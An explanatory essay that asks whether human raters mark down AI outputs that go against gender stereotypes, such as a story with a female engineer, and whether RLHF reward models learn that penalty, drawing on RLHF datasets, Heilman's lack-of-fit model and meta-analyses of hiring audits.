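# Do human raters penalise counter-stereotypical AI outputs, and do reward models learn the penalty?

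## How do human ratings become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers collect many judgements, fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. They use RLHF for both language models and image generators, mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity or the quality of a story. Suppose a user asks a language model for a short story about an engineer who saves a failing bridge, and the model produces two. The stories are equally well written and share a plot, but the engineer is a man in one and a woman in the other. A rater sees both and has to pick the better one.

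If the stories really are equally good, the picks should split about evenly over many raters. A lopsided split means that something other than quality is influencing the raters. One possible explanation from social psychology is Madeline Heilman's lack-of-fit model, which holds that when a group's stereotype seems not to match what a role requires, people expect less of its members and then judge their work lower. Whether this matters for AI training depends on two separate questions: whether raters mark an output down for going against a stereotype when its quality is the same, and whether a reward model, which is trained to predict the ratings, would learn that penalty. The answers can differ, because a penalty in the ratings might be too small or too rare for a reward model to pick up. A reward model might also favour male engineers even if the raters don't, because developers build it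 from a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

### Collecting the comparisons

RLHF for chat assistants took its standard form from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, so that it would respond to requests instead of just continuing the text. They then sampled four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A contractor scored each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it "denigrates a protected class"), and ranked all the outputs for that prompt. Ranking K outputs yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons.

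The InstructGPT team encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, and a tie is the right answer for the two engineer stories. Other projects don't allow ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) used a scale on which either response can be slightly better, better or much better, with no midpoint. A rater who finds the stories equal must still prefer one (or declare both invalid), and some small consideration will determine which.

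How much such a lean means is open to dispute. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, rather than report one they already had. They grant that raters probably do have stable preferences where one output is clearly better. When two stories are equally good, however, a lean toward one could be weak and change from day to day, yet still run in the same direction across many raters. The inconsistency in the rating data they examined did have a direction, since removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

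Raters can also choose only among outputs that a model produces. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, although many people in their five-country survey preferred such responses. The same problem could arise with the engineer. If the model makes nearly every engineer a man, raters almost never compare a male engineer with a female one, and the data contain almost no information about which they would choose.

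### Who rates, and what they know

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and the numbers of men and women were nearly equal. Ouyang and colleagues had screened the contractors for skill at spotting sensitive content and for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, so they were not a random sample even of the available contractors. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe this screening as a clear selection effect and warn that the make-up of a rater pool can introduce implicit biases that are hard to predict.

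Other pools have different demographics. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, though 57% of those on general tasks were in the United States and 17% in Britain. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a team of image annotators that was 56% female and 89% aged between 18 and 40. These groups may well differ in what they expect an engineer to look like, so a result from one pool may not hold in another.

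Ouyang and colleagues told raters to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and "harmless" included not using biased language against a group. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Wang and colleagues had raters score correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then give a preference and a short written reason for it. None of those five scores concerns who a story is about. Wang and colleagues also filtered out material containing bias and stereotypes before the rating began. That would remove an openly sexist story, but it would probably leave in both engineer stories, since neither is objectionable on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), still lists as an open question whether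 professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

Raters usually have no named human author to judge. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference describe the task as comparing "two responses from different AI models". This differs from a manager assessing an employee, because a rater reading a story about a woman knows that no woman wrote it. Any mismatch with a stereotype is in the character (or, in other tasks, in the person pictured or the voice the model adopts), so raters would penalise the response only if their reaction to that mismatch affected their judgement of the whole response.

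### From choices to scores

A pile of choices has to become something a computer can optimise, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every output has a score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one output to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As Lambert points out, only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Solving for the difference gives the natural logarithm of the odds:

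$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the outputs of their largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, a log-odds gap of about 1.73 (the natural logarithm of 0.85/0.15). When GPT-3 had a prompt written to help it follow instructions, raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, a gap of 0.90. These figures are rough because they treat a win rate over many different prompts as if it came from a single comparison. If 55 raters in 100 chose the story with the male engineer, the gap would be 0.20, roughly a ninth of the gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 without the added prompt.

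The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, training reduces the quantity

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1+exp(−z)), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. This loss is close to zero when the chosen output already scores far above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. With 55 choices one way and 45 the other on the same two stories, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.20. Nothing in it separates a preference for better prose from a preference for male engineers.

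Real datasets seldom repeat one pair a hundred times, so a reward model has to generalise from many pairs that differ in many ways at once, and from raters who often disagree. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To test how much the reward models depended on particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters in the held-out group with 69.6%. The models had therefore mostly learned preferences that the raters shared. Generalising to new raters is desirable if the shared preference is for clear writing, but a stereotype that most raters hold would generalise just as well.

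Filtering out noisy ratings can also enlarge a small preference before training starts. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed best, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They excluded pairs that rounded to zero from reward model training, so a pair with three "slightly better" ratings is kept only if all three favour the same response. If exactly three raters each rate one story "slightly better", and each independently favours the man's story with probability 0.55, all three favour the man's story about 17% of the time and the woman's about 9% of the time. The man's story therefore wins about 65% of the pairs that are kept.

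### From scores to a trained model

The last step trains the policy, the model that produces the outputs. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, so the reward model's scores took the place of human ratings. They also subtracted a penalty when the policy diverged from the starting model. Without this penalty, a policy can learn to produce outputs that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

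Suppose the policy is asked for stories about an engineer and writes some about men and some about women. If the reward model scored the stories about men 0.20 higher, all else equal, training would shift the mix towards men. The size of the shift would depend on how strongly the developers optimize for reward. Some developers train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, using Direct Preference Optimization, but the preferences in the data still shape the result.

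RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that a program can verify, so a rater's taste has little influence there. But Wang and colleagues give a story's creativity, pace and plot as examples of qualities that are hard to check this way.

### Human labels and AI labels

Much preference data no longer comes from people. UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used open datasets, has 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 scored every response, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). A popular version of the dataset pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three, chosen at random. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) puts GPT-4's agreement with human judgements in that dataset at only 59–68%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses a large language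 model as the judge, which scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness.

Cost explains a good part of this. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, and AI data low noise and high bias. The rule is fair as a general guide, but human data can still carry stereotypes, because using many raters cancels out random errors but not a stereotype that most of them share.

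Many datasets mix human and AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, people carefully verified a small set of pairs, which the team used to test the reward model and as examples for the AI labellers. Language models produced that stage's training labels, which covered about a million pairs. The much larger second stage involved no human annotation.

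Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels is unknown for the leading commercial models, but that the companies still value human data as a competitive advantage. This limits what we can infer about human raters from a finished reward model. If a reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored the story about the male engineer higher, the difference might come from GPT-4's labels or from the language model the reward model was built on, even if no human rater preferred that story. Human raters could still have influenced the score indirectly, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF. Testing whether human raters penalise the story about the woman requires showing people both stories and counting which one they prefer.

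## What does the lack-of-fit model predict?

Madeline Heilman, a psychologist at New York University, introduced the lack-of-fit model in *Sex bias in work settings* (1983) to explain bias at work. She restated it in *Description and Prescription* (2001) and, with Suzette Caleo and Francesca Manzi, in the review *Women at Work* (2023). Almost all of the research concerns women in jobs that people associate with men, such as engineering or senior management, though the model's logic is not specific to women.

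### From a stereotype to a low rating

The model starts with a stereotype, a widely shared belief about what the members of a group are like. Gender researchers usually sort these beliefs into agency (assertiveness, ambition, getting things done) and communality (kindness, helpfulness, concern for others). People tend to think that men are agentic and women are communal, and that each sex lacks what the other has. These beliefs do change over time. Heilman, Caleo and Manzi cite an analysis of American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, which found that the gap in perceived competence had faded, but that men's perceived lead in agency had changed little and women's perceived lead in communality had grown.

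People stereotype jobs as well, and see a job as male-typed when they think it requires agentic traits, or simply because most of those who do it are men. Some jobs seem more male-typed than others. Heilman, Manzi and Braun suggest in *Presumed incompetent* that managing a daycare centre may seem less masculine than managing at a financial services firm. They also report that in one large financial company women received worse evaluations than men in line jobs such as sales, but not in staff jobs such as human resources. *Are leader stereotypes masculine?*, a meta-analysis, found that people picture leaders as less masculine in education than in other fields, and less masculine in middle-status positions than in high-status ones.

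According to the lack-of-fit model, an evaluator considering a woman for a male-typed job compares what they assume she is like with what the job seems to need, finds a poor match and expects her to do badly. The worse the match, the worse they expect her to do. The model therefore predicts no penalty for women in jobs seen as neutral, and a penalty for men in jobs associated with women. Heilman, Manzi and Braun cite a meta-analysis of 49 studies of hiring decisions that found a bias against women for male-typed jobs, a bias against men for female-typed jobs and no bias for other jobs.

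Heilman argues that a low expectation of a woman leads to a low rating by distorting what the evaluator takes from her record or work. The evaluator may overlook praise in a reference letter because it doesn't fit, or notice it and attribute the success to luck or an easy task. They may also interpret the same behaviour differently in women and men. In Heilman's example, being on the phone often is more likely to look like slacking in a woman and like productive work in a man. People also remember what fitted their expectations better than what didn't, and sometimes "remember" things that never happened. As a result, the evaluator gives identical work a lower rating and may sincerely believe that it is worse.

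### Misfit and defiance

In the original lack-of-fit model, a woman gets poor evaluations because the evaluator assumes that she conforms to the stereotype of women and that people who fit it are bad at the job. This differs from punishing her for defying the stereotype, because she need not have behaved unusually.

This changes some of the predictions. If evaluators mark a woman down because they assume she fits the female stereotype, anything that makes her seem more typically feminine should hurt her in a male-typed job, and good evidence that she is atypical should help. Studies in the 2023 review fit the first prediction. Evaluators saw physically attractive women as less qualified for traditionally male positions (the "beauty is beastly" effect). They also saw mothers who applied for jobs as less agentic than other women, and therefore less competent.

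Low expectations of women come from descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what women are like. Heilman treats prescriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about how women *should* be, as a second source of bias. These explain why women are penalised for defying a stereotype. When a woman does something that women are not supposed to do, others disapprove and dislike or disparage her, a reaction psychologists call backlash. Dominance, open ambition and anger can all provoke it, and so can failing to do something that people expect of women. Heilman, Caleo and Manzi report that not helping a struggling colleague hurt women's evaluations more than men's, while helping benefited only the men.

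A woman's success at a man's job can be enough to provoke backlash, because people infer that she must have behaved like a man to succeed. Heilman describes an experiment in which participants judged either a male or a female manager, presented identically. Some learned that the manager's performance had not yet been reviewed, and others that the manager was a top performer.

| What participants knew | Competence | Liking |
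|---|---|---|
| Performance not yet reviewed | Woman rated lower | Woman rated higher |
| Clearly a top performer | No difference | Woman rated far lower |

Before the review, raters had low expectations of the woman, as the descriptive pathway predicts, but did not dislike her. Proof of her success raised her competence rating to the man's level but made her much less likeable. A follow-up study found the dislike only when the job was male-typed. Another varied how likeable a manager was and found that this affected decisions about rewards, so dislike can reduce a woman's rewards at work even if everyone agrees that she is competent. A single overall rating might have placed the woman below the man in both conditions without showing that the reasons differed.

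The American legal case *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* is an example of this from outside the laboratory. Ann Hopkins had billed more hours than any other candidate for partnership at a major accounting firm and brought in $25 million of business. The firm turned her down and told her she was "too macho" and needed a course at charm school.

It is less clear why success should make a woman disliked. Heilman notes that people tend to see successful men as merely lacking in warmth, but successful women as actively cold, selfish and bitter. In 2001 she could not tell whether the broken norm caused the dislike directly or whether people disliked the traits they attributed to the woman. *Behind Closed Doors* proposes that people also hold an "uncommunal" stereotype of women, which gives them another way to explain a woman's success and a reason to distrust her. If so, some of what looks like punishment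 for breaking a norm would come from a belief about what women are like, and the two pathways would be harder to separate than Heilman's account suggests.

### What strengthens or weakens each pathway

Low expectations distort evaluations most when the evidence is ambiguous. Whether someone is an inspiring boss is much easier to misjudge than how much they sold last year. A mixed record also leaves room for bias, because evaluators can decide how much each part counts, and studies have found that people adjust these weights to justify the choice they prefer. Changes in performance can be ambiguous too. In a male-typed setting, participants were quicker to lower their opinion of a woman than of a man when performance declined, and slower to raise it when performance improved.

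Joint work creates a similar problem because it is unclear who deserves the credit. Heilman, Caleo and Manzi cite a study of economists in which women got less credit than men for papers written with co-authors, but not for papers written alone. More information prevents the bias only if it is relevant to the job and unambiguous. By that standard, choosing the better of two competent short stories leaves a great deal of room for expectations to influence the decision.

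The descriptive pathway also depends on how strongly the role is associated with one gender and how much attention people pay to gender. Being the only woman in a group tends to increase the bias. Evaluators are less biased when they have to justify their decisions or when their own results depend on choosing well, because both give them a reason to judge carefully. Heilman and Caleo (2018) divide the remedies into those that make women seem better suited to the role and those that keep low expectations from influencing the judgement.

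Heilman expects such measures to do much less against backlash. An evaluator who disapproves of a woman's success has not misread the evidence, so reading it more carefully won't change their opinion. Backlash is weaker if the woman also seems caring, or if people can attribute her behaviour to something other than her character. For example, women who negotiate for higher pay attract less hostility if they say someone else suggested it or if they are negotiating on another person's behalf.

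A strongly male-typed role, such as a military post, should strengthen both low expectations of women and backlash against women who succeed. Other conditions weaken one bias and strengthen the other. Clear proof of ability removes the grounds for low expectations but can provoke backlash. Motherhood makes a job applicant seem less competent, but it makes a woman who has already succeeded more likeable. Whether such a detail helps or hurts a woman therefore depends on which bias is operating, so a study that varies the detail can help to tell the two apart.

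### Role congruity theory

Eagly and Karau (2002), in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, proposed that the mismatch between the female gender role and leadership leads to two forms of prejudice. People see women as less promising leaders than men, and they think less of the behaviour that leadership requires when a woman does it. These two forms of prejudice, which the paper combines in a single theory, are close to Heilman's two pathways.

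Koenig (2007), in *Testing and Extending Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice*, also applied role congruity theory to any group whose stereotype does not match a social role, and examined prejudice against men and people with a mental illness as well as women. Manzi (2019), in *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, points out that a theory based on mismatch should be symmetrical. If a female engineer suffers from low expectations, so should a male nurse. Both theories therefore make a prediction that studies of women alone cannot test.

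The evidence that Manzi reviews is mixed. Some studies found a penalty for men, including one in which employers in female-dominated fields called back fewer men than equally qualified women. Others found what the sociologist Christine Williams named the "glass escalator", in which men in these fields have an advantage in hiring and rise faster than their female colleagues. Further large studies have found little sign of the escalator. One explanation for a male advantage is that workplaces value stereotypically masculine traits almost everywhere, even in jobs that mostly women do. Both fit and the status of the group would then matter. The male nurse is therefore a useful check, because if people marked down the female engineer but not the male nurse, mismatch alone could not explain the difference.

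### Expectancy violation

Heilman's descriptive pathway predicts that judgements of a person shift towards the group's stereotype, whereas expectancy-violation theory predicts that they shift away from it. Someone who turns out better than expected should get a higher rating than an equally good person who was expected to be that good, and someone who turns out worse than expected should get a lower one. Part of the reasoning is that obstacles make success more impressive. For example, people who believe that a woman had to overcome discrimination to become an engineer may conclude that she must be exceptionally able.

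Jussim, Coleman and Lerch (1987), in *The Nature of Stereotypes*, tested this with race and social class. They showed 200 white students at an American university slides of male job applicants and played recordings of each applicant's interview answers. The applicants were Black or white, wore an expensive-looking suit or shabbier clothes, and spoke standard or nonstandard English. Each man in the slides appeared in both kinds of clothing and each speaker recorded both kinds of English, so the comparisons of class and dialect used the same people. The scores below combine eleven ratings, including intelligence, competence, likelihood of being hired and how much the student would like to work with the applicant.

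| Appearance and speech | Black applicant | White applicant | Prediction of expectancy-violation theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-class, standard English | 84.0 | 72.5 | Black applicant higher |
| Upper-class, nonstandard English | 70.5 | 51.5 | Black applicant higher |
| Lower-class, standard English | 61.1 | 58.7 | No difference |
| Lower-class, nonstandard English | 41.7 | 42.6 | Black applicant higher |

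The differences in the upper-class pairs were statistically significant and those in the lower-class pairs were not, so three of the four predictions held. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests. A rival theory, that people judge outsiders along fewer dimensions and therefore more extremely, also predicts the result for the upper-class applicants with standard English. Jussim and colleagues did not measure what the students expected of each group, but inferred it from earlier research. Each student also rated both Black and white applicants, which may have made some wary of appearing prejudiced.

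Heilman accepts that unexpected success can raise a rating. In what she calls a "boomerang effect", a woman who undeniably succeeds at a male-typed task, and clearly through her own efforts, gets a higher competence rating than an equally successful man. Manzi likewise cites studies in which people preferred unambiguously successful women to equally qualified men. One way to reconcile the theories is that raters judge ambiguous work as closer to the stereotype than it is, and outstanding work as further from it, but I would not rely too heavily on this explanation.

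The upper-class applicants in the 1987 experiment wore a good suit and answered two interview questions. None of this was outstanding, but raters still judged the Black applicants more favourably than the white ones.

### Shifting standards

A higher rating may also mean less than it seems to. According to the psychologist Monica Biernat's theory of shifting standards, people adjust the meaning of words such as "good" and "competent" to what they expect of the group, so "very competent" can mean "very competent for a woman". In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, she uses height as an example. Michelle Obama is 5 feet 11 inches tall and Barack Obama is 6 feet 1, but most people would call her very tall and him just tall, because they compare her with other women and him with other men.

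A bias can therefore disappear, or even reverse, on a subjective scale but show up on one that means the same thing for everybody. In one of Biernat's studies, participants judged a female applicant for a chief-of-staff job to be more competent than an identical man, but expected her to score lower on tests of job skills. At a Wall Street law firm, supervisors wrote more favourable comments about junior women than about junior men, but gave the women lower numerical ratings, and it was the ratings that mattered for promotion. Biernat and Manis (1994), in *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments*, concluded more generally that subjective judgements may fail to reveal the stereotypes that judges hold.

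People who receive feedback seem to make the same adjustment. Biernat and Danaher (2011), in *Interpreting and reacting to feedback in stereotype-relevant performance domains*, gave 46 students identical, mildly negative feedback on a leadership task. Women and men found it equally negative, but when they had to translate it into a letter grade and a cash award, the women guessed lower, averaging 1.96 on a five-point scale against the men's 2.58.

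Shifting standards could also explain part of the 1987 result. Ten of the eleven ratings used subjective scales from 1 to 10. For the eleventh, students chose the kind of job that suited the applicant, from unskilled labour to professional work, which is closer to a common standard. Among the upper-class applicants with standard English, the Black man scored higher on competence (7.82 against 7.27), but his advantage disappeared on the choice of job (3.38 against 3.45). Among the upper-class applicants with nonstandard English, the advantage remained on the choice of job (2.98 against 2.24), so shifting standards can't be the whole explanation.

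Biernat reports that stereotypes tend to reappear in direct comparisons, as they do on objective scales. The InstructGPT contractors both scored and ranked outputs, so their scores and rankings could conflict if her finding applies to such work. A rater might score the story about the female engineer as high as the story about the man, or higher, and still choose the man's story when comparing the two directly.

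## How large is the penalty when people judge people?

The lack-of-fit model predicts that evaluators will rate a woman's good work in a male-typed job lower than a man's, and expectancy-violation theory predicts that they will rate it higher. Both effects could be real, so the question is which is larger, and by how much. Researchers usually test this by changing only the name on the work. Some evaluators read a CV or report with a man's name on it and others read the same text with a woman's, so only the name or chance can explain a difference in their average ratings. In laboratory studies, the evaluators are students or professionals who know they are taking part in research. In audits, researchers send made-up job applications to real employers and count the positive replies, or callbacks.

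### Credit for a shared success

Heilman and Haynes, in *No Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2005), had 60 New York University undergraduates read about a man and a woman who had built an investment portfolio together. The portfolio was excellent, with a score of 92 out of 100. All the students saw the same eight ratings, each "very good" or "excellent", but half the forms presented them as ratings of one person and half as ratings of the pair. Each student then evaluated either the man or the woman.

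When the form was about the individual, students judged the woman as competent as the man. When it was about the pair, they judged her significantly less competent and less influential. The students' own gender made no difference. In two further experiments, the penalty disappeared when the structure of the task made it clear who had done what, or when students had clear evidence of the woman's earlier competence. The penalty therefore depended on students lacking this information, and they seem to have relied on their expectations instead.

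The study is too small to estimate the size of the penalty reliably. With about 15 students in each of four conditions, a difference between two conditions has to exceed roughly 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The study would usually miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and if it did detect one by luck, the estimate would be more than three times too large.

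Pooling many experiments reduces this problem. Koch, D'Mello and Sackett (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Stereotypes and Bias in Experimental Simulations*, gathered 136 effect sizes and grouped the jobs by whether most workers were men, most were women, or neither. This grouping is essential because the earlier meta-analysis of 49 studies found that the direction of the bias depended on the type of job, so an average over all jobs could be close to zero even if the bias in each type were large.

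### Ratings inside one company

The same thing can happen in a company's records. *When Fit Is Fundamental* (Lyness and Heilman, 2006) examined the ratings of 448 senior and upper-middle managers, 100 of them women, at the financial company where women did worse in line jobs but not in staff jobs. Superiors scored each manager from 1 to 3 on nine aspects of performance, for a total between 9 and 27.

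| Type of job | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|
| Line (such as sales or operations) | 20.57 | 21.44 |
| Staff (such as human resources) | 22.48 | 21.94 |

The standard deviation was 2.97, so women were 0.29 standard deviations below men in line jobs and 0.18 above them in staff jobs. Across all jobs, the gap was almost zero.

The line-job result is uncertain. Only about 37 women held line jobs, and the significant test compared them with all the other managers combined. A direct comparison with the roughly 188 men in line jobs gives a difference of about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. The study was also observational, so the women in line jobs may actually have performed worse. Lyness and Heilman think this unlikely, because the women who were later promoted had higher ratings than the promoted men (23.89 against 22.31). But that finding concerns the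 standard for promotion and is little evidence of how well the average woman in a line job performed.

### Audits of employers

Audits avoid this problem, because the researchers decide what goes into each application. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, obtained data from 57 audits that randomised the applicant's gender. Across all of them, a woman's name raised the callback rate by 1.2 percentage points. Galos and Coppock attach little importance to this average, since it depends on which jobs researchers happened to study. They instead estimated the effect separately for each occupation and related it to the share of workers who are women:

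$$\text{effect of a woman's name} = -3.02 + 8.15 \times \text{share of women}$$

The effect is in percentage points, and the share of women runs from 0 to 1. The expected effect of a woman's name is about −3 points in an occupation with no women and about +5 in one with no men. It is zero where women are 37% of the workforce and −1.8 points where they are 15%.

The true effects vary across occupations around this line, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If that variation is roughly normal, employers would favour women in about three in ten of the occupations where 15% of workers are women. Individual audits are also too small to detect the pattern reliably. Of the 37 studies that could estimate the slope on their own, only seven found a significant one. Failed replications and contradictory results are therefore likely even if the pattern is real.

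Audits do not show why employers made their choices. An employer may doubt that a woman can do the job or may prefer to hire a man, and either could lead them not to call her back. Audits also provide little evidence of whether successful women face backlash, because most test the first stage of hiring for fairly junior jobs. Galos and Coppock mention one exception, in which women received fewer callbacks than men when they applied for jobs above their current level. Employers may have penalised these women for ambition, or may have doubted that they were ready.

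Galos and Coppock also pooled survey experiments, in which people judge hypothetical candidates and have nothing at stake. This smaller part of their analysis may be more relevant to people who rate AI outputs. Their search for these experiments was not exhaustive, but the slope ran in the same direction.

Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, covered 37 audits and 243,202 applications, all in the United States. They found no significant gender gap overall, but again the share of women in an occupation predicted which gender employers favoured. The table converts some of their results into the ratio of men's callback rate to women's, so a number above 1 means employers favoured men.

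| Occupation | Men's rate ÷ women's rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.47 | 0.33–0.67 |
| Administrative | 0.73 | 0.61–0.88 |
| Information technology | 0.95 | 0.83–1.08 |
| Management | 0.99 | 0.85–1.16 |
| Manufacturing | 1.38 | 0.87–2.20 |
| Engineer | 1.58 | 0.84–2.97 |
| Lawyer | 1.75 | 0.76–4.06 |

The estimate for engineers is large, but it rests on so little data that a modest advantage for women is also compatible with the results. The estimates for management and information technology have much narrower intervals and show almost no gap, although many people associate both fields with men. The table shows clear bias only against men.

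Park and Oh also found that neither an occupation's prestige nor its wages nor its skill level predicted the bias. This somewhat supports fit rather than status as the explanation, since a bias based on status should have grown with pay and prestige. In female-dominated occupations, white women had an advantage over white men, but Black women had none over Black men. The estimates for Black applicants are imprecise, so the difference may be smaller than it appears.

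### Has the penalty for women disappeared?

*On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on change over time. The team pooled 85 audits from 1976 to 2020, covering 361,645 job applications, after registering their methods in advance and recruiting independent experts to criticise them. In male-typed and gender-balanced jobs, discrimination against women declined, and from 2009 employers slightly favoured women. Discrimination against men in female-typed jobs did not change.

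*Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time* (Dolan, 2024) reports that, over the whole period, men's odds of a callback were 0.97 times women's in male-typed and balanced jobs combined, and 0.75 times women's in female-typed jobs. Before 1991, employers favoured men, particularly in male-typed jobs.

This seems to conflict with the 3-point loss that Galos and Coppock found for women in the most male-dominated occupations. Grouping balanced jobs with male-typed ones probably explains part of the difference. Their fitted line predicts a gain of about 1 point for women in an occupation that is half female, and such gains could hide a small penalty in male-typed jobs. Old data are unlikely to explain much of the difference, because most of the audits that Galos and Coppock used date from after 2005. Park and Oh found no significant trend in the American audits, but most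 of those took place after 2010, which is a short period for detecting one.

Most likely, employers now penalise women very little in the average male-typed job, and a small penalty survives where nearly all the workers are men. Schaerer and colleagues asked 499 members of the public and 312 scientists to predict the results, and both groups overestimated the remaining bias against women. According to Unsafe Science's *No Evidence for Workplace Sex Discrimination*, the public thought men were three times as likely as women to get a callback between 2009 and 2020, and the scientists thought they were twice as likely.

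That article treats the results as part of a wider failure by psychologists, who repeatedly announce biases that later prove exaggerated or impossible to replicate. The criticism is fair for large claims based on small experiments. But the title goes too far, because the article itself reports that employers were much less likely to call back men for female-typed jobs, which is sex discrimination.

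By contrast, Galos and Coppock describe an often-cited experiment by Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) in which both male and female science faculty at research universities rated men as more competent and hireable than equally qualified women. The audits do not directly contradict this result, since they measure callbacks from ordinary employers, not professors' ratings of competence. But the experiment is a single study and covers only one profession, so it should not set expectations for a large and varied pool of raters when hundreds of thousands of applications point to a smaller effect.

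### Men in female-typed work

The evidence of a penalty for men is more consistent. In Sweden, Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna (2021) sent 3,200 applications to employers in 15 occupations. They found that women had an advantage in female-dominated occupations and found no discrimination against women in male-dominated ones, according to PsyPost. In an American audit described on The Society Pages, women were 52% more likely than men to get a callback for middle-class jobs in female-dominated occupations, but employers excluded women from male-dominated working-class jobs.

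Some researchers expected men to have an advantage in female-dominated occupations, an idea known as the "glass escalator". That advantage could coexist with a penalty in hiring, since an employer might hesitate to hire a male nurse but promote him quickly once he has the job. Galos and Coppock cite observational studies in which men already working in these occupations did not seem to earn less, but studies of men who got the job cannot show how employers treated those who didn't.

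To explain why this bias has lasted while the one against women has faded, Manzi argues that people are slower to recognise discrimination when they don't think of the victim's group as disadvantaged, or when the job has low status and exclusion seems to do little harm. Campaigns against bias have also concentrated on women in male-typed work. If this explanation is right, raters who take care to be fair to a female engineer may not take the same care with a male nurse.

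### How much does good information help?

In audit studies, employers in some occupations treat men and women differently even when their applications show equal qualifications. Galos and Coppock point out that employers can always guess about what a CV leaves out, such as how someone will behave at work. The superiors in Lyness and Heilman's study knew the managers they rated far better than an employer knows an applicant, but they still gave women in line jobs the lowest ratings. The portfolio experiments suggest that information reduces the bias when it settles the specific point in doubt.

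A person rating an AI-written story can see the whole story and doesn't have to guess how its author will perform later. But the rater has no score, such as 92 out of 100, to show how good the story is. I expect the first difference to matter more for factual answers and the second for fiction, though neither the audits nor the laboratory studies test this.

### A plausible range for today's raters

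The table converts these results to the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model so that they can be compared with a reward model's scores. The conversion is rough because an employer decides whether an applicant is good enough for a callback, while a rater chooses between two outputs. For the audits that report percentage points, the table assumes a 25% callback rate for men. For the company ratings, it uses the chance that a randomly chosen man in a line job scores higher than a randomly chosen woman.

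| Evidence | Log-odds penalty for going against the stereotype | Equivalent choices for the stereotypical option, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, male-typed and balanced jobs (Schaerer and colleagues) | −0.03 | 49 |
| Women, occupation with 15% women (Galos and Coppock) | 0.10 | 52 |
| Women, occupation with no women (Galos and Coppock) | 0.17 | 54 |
| Women, line jobs in one company (Lyness and Heilman) | 0.33 | 58 |
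| Men, female-typed jobs (Schaerer and colleagues) | 0.29 | 57 |

The company figure deserves the least weight, because it rests on few women and may include real differences in performance.

Even a small penalty can have a noticeable effect when selection is strict, as *Bias in Context* argues for hiring. Suppose evaluators rate women a tenth of a standard deviation lower than equally good men, and an employer accepts only people who reach a cutoff that 1% of the men meet. If the ratings are normally distributed, about 0.76% of the women would meet it, roughly a quarter fewer.

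The results of these audits may also not apply to raters in other countries. Galos and Coppock found only a handful of audits in Asia, Africa and South America, whereas 44% of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Heilman and colleagues cite a United Nations report in which more than 40% of people worldwide said that men make better business executives. Some rater pools may therefore hold stronger stereotypes than the employers in most audits, though people who endorse a stereotype in a survey may not apply it when they rate a story.

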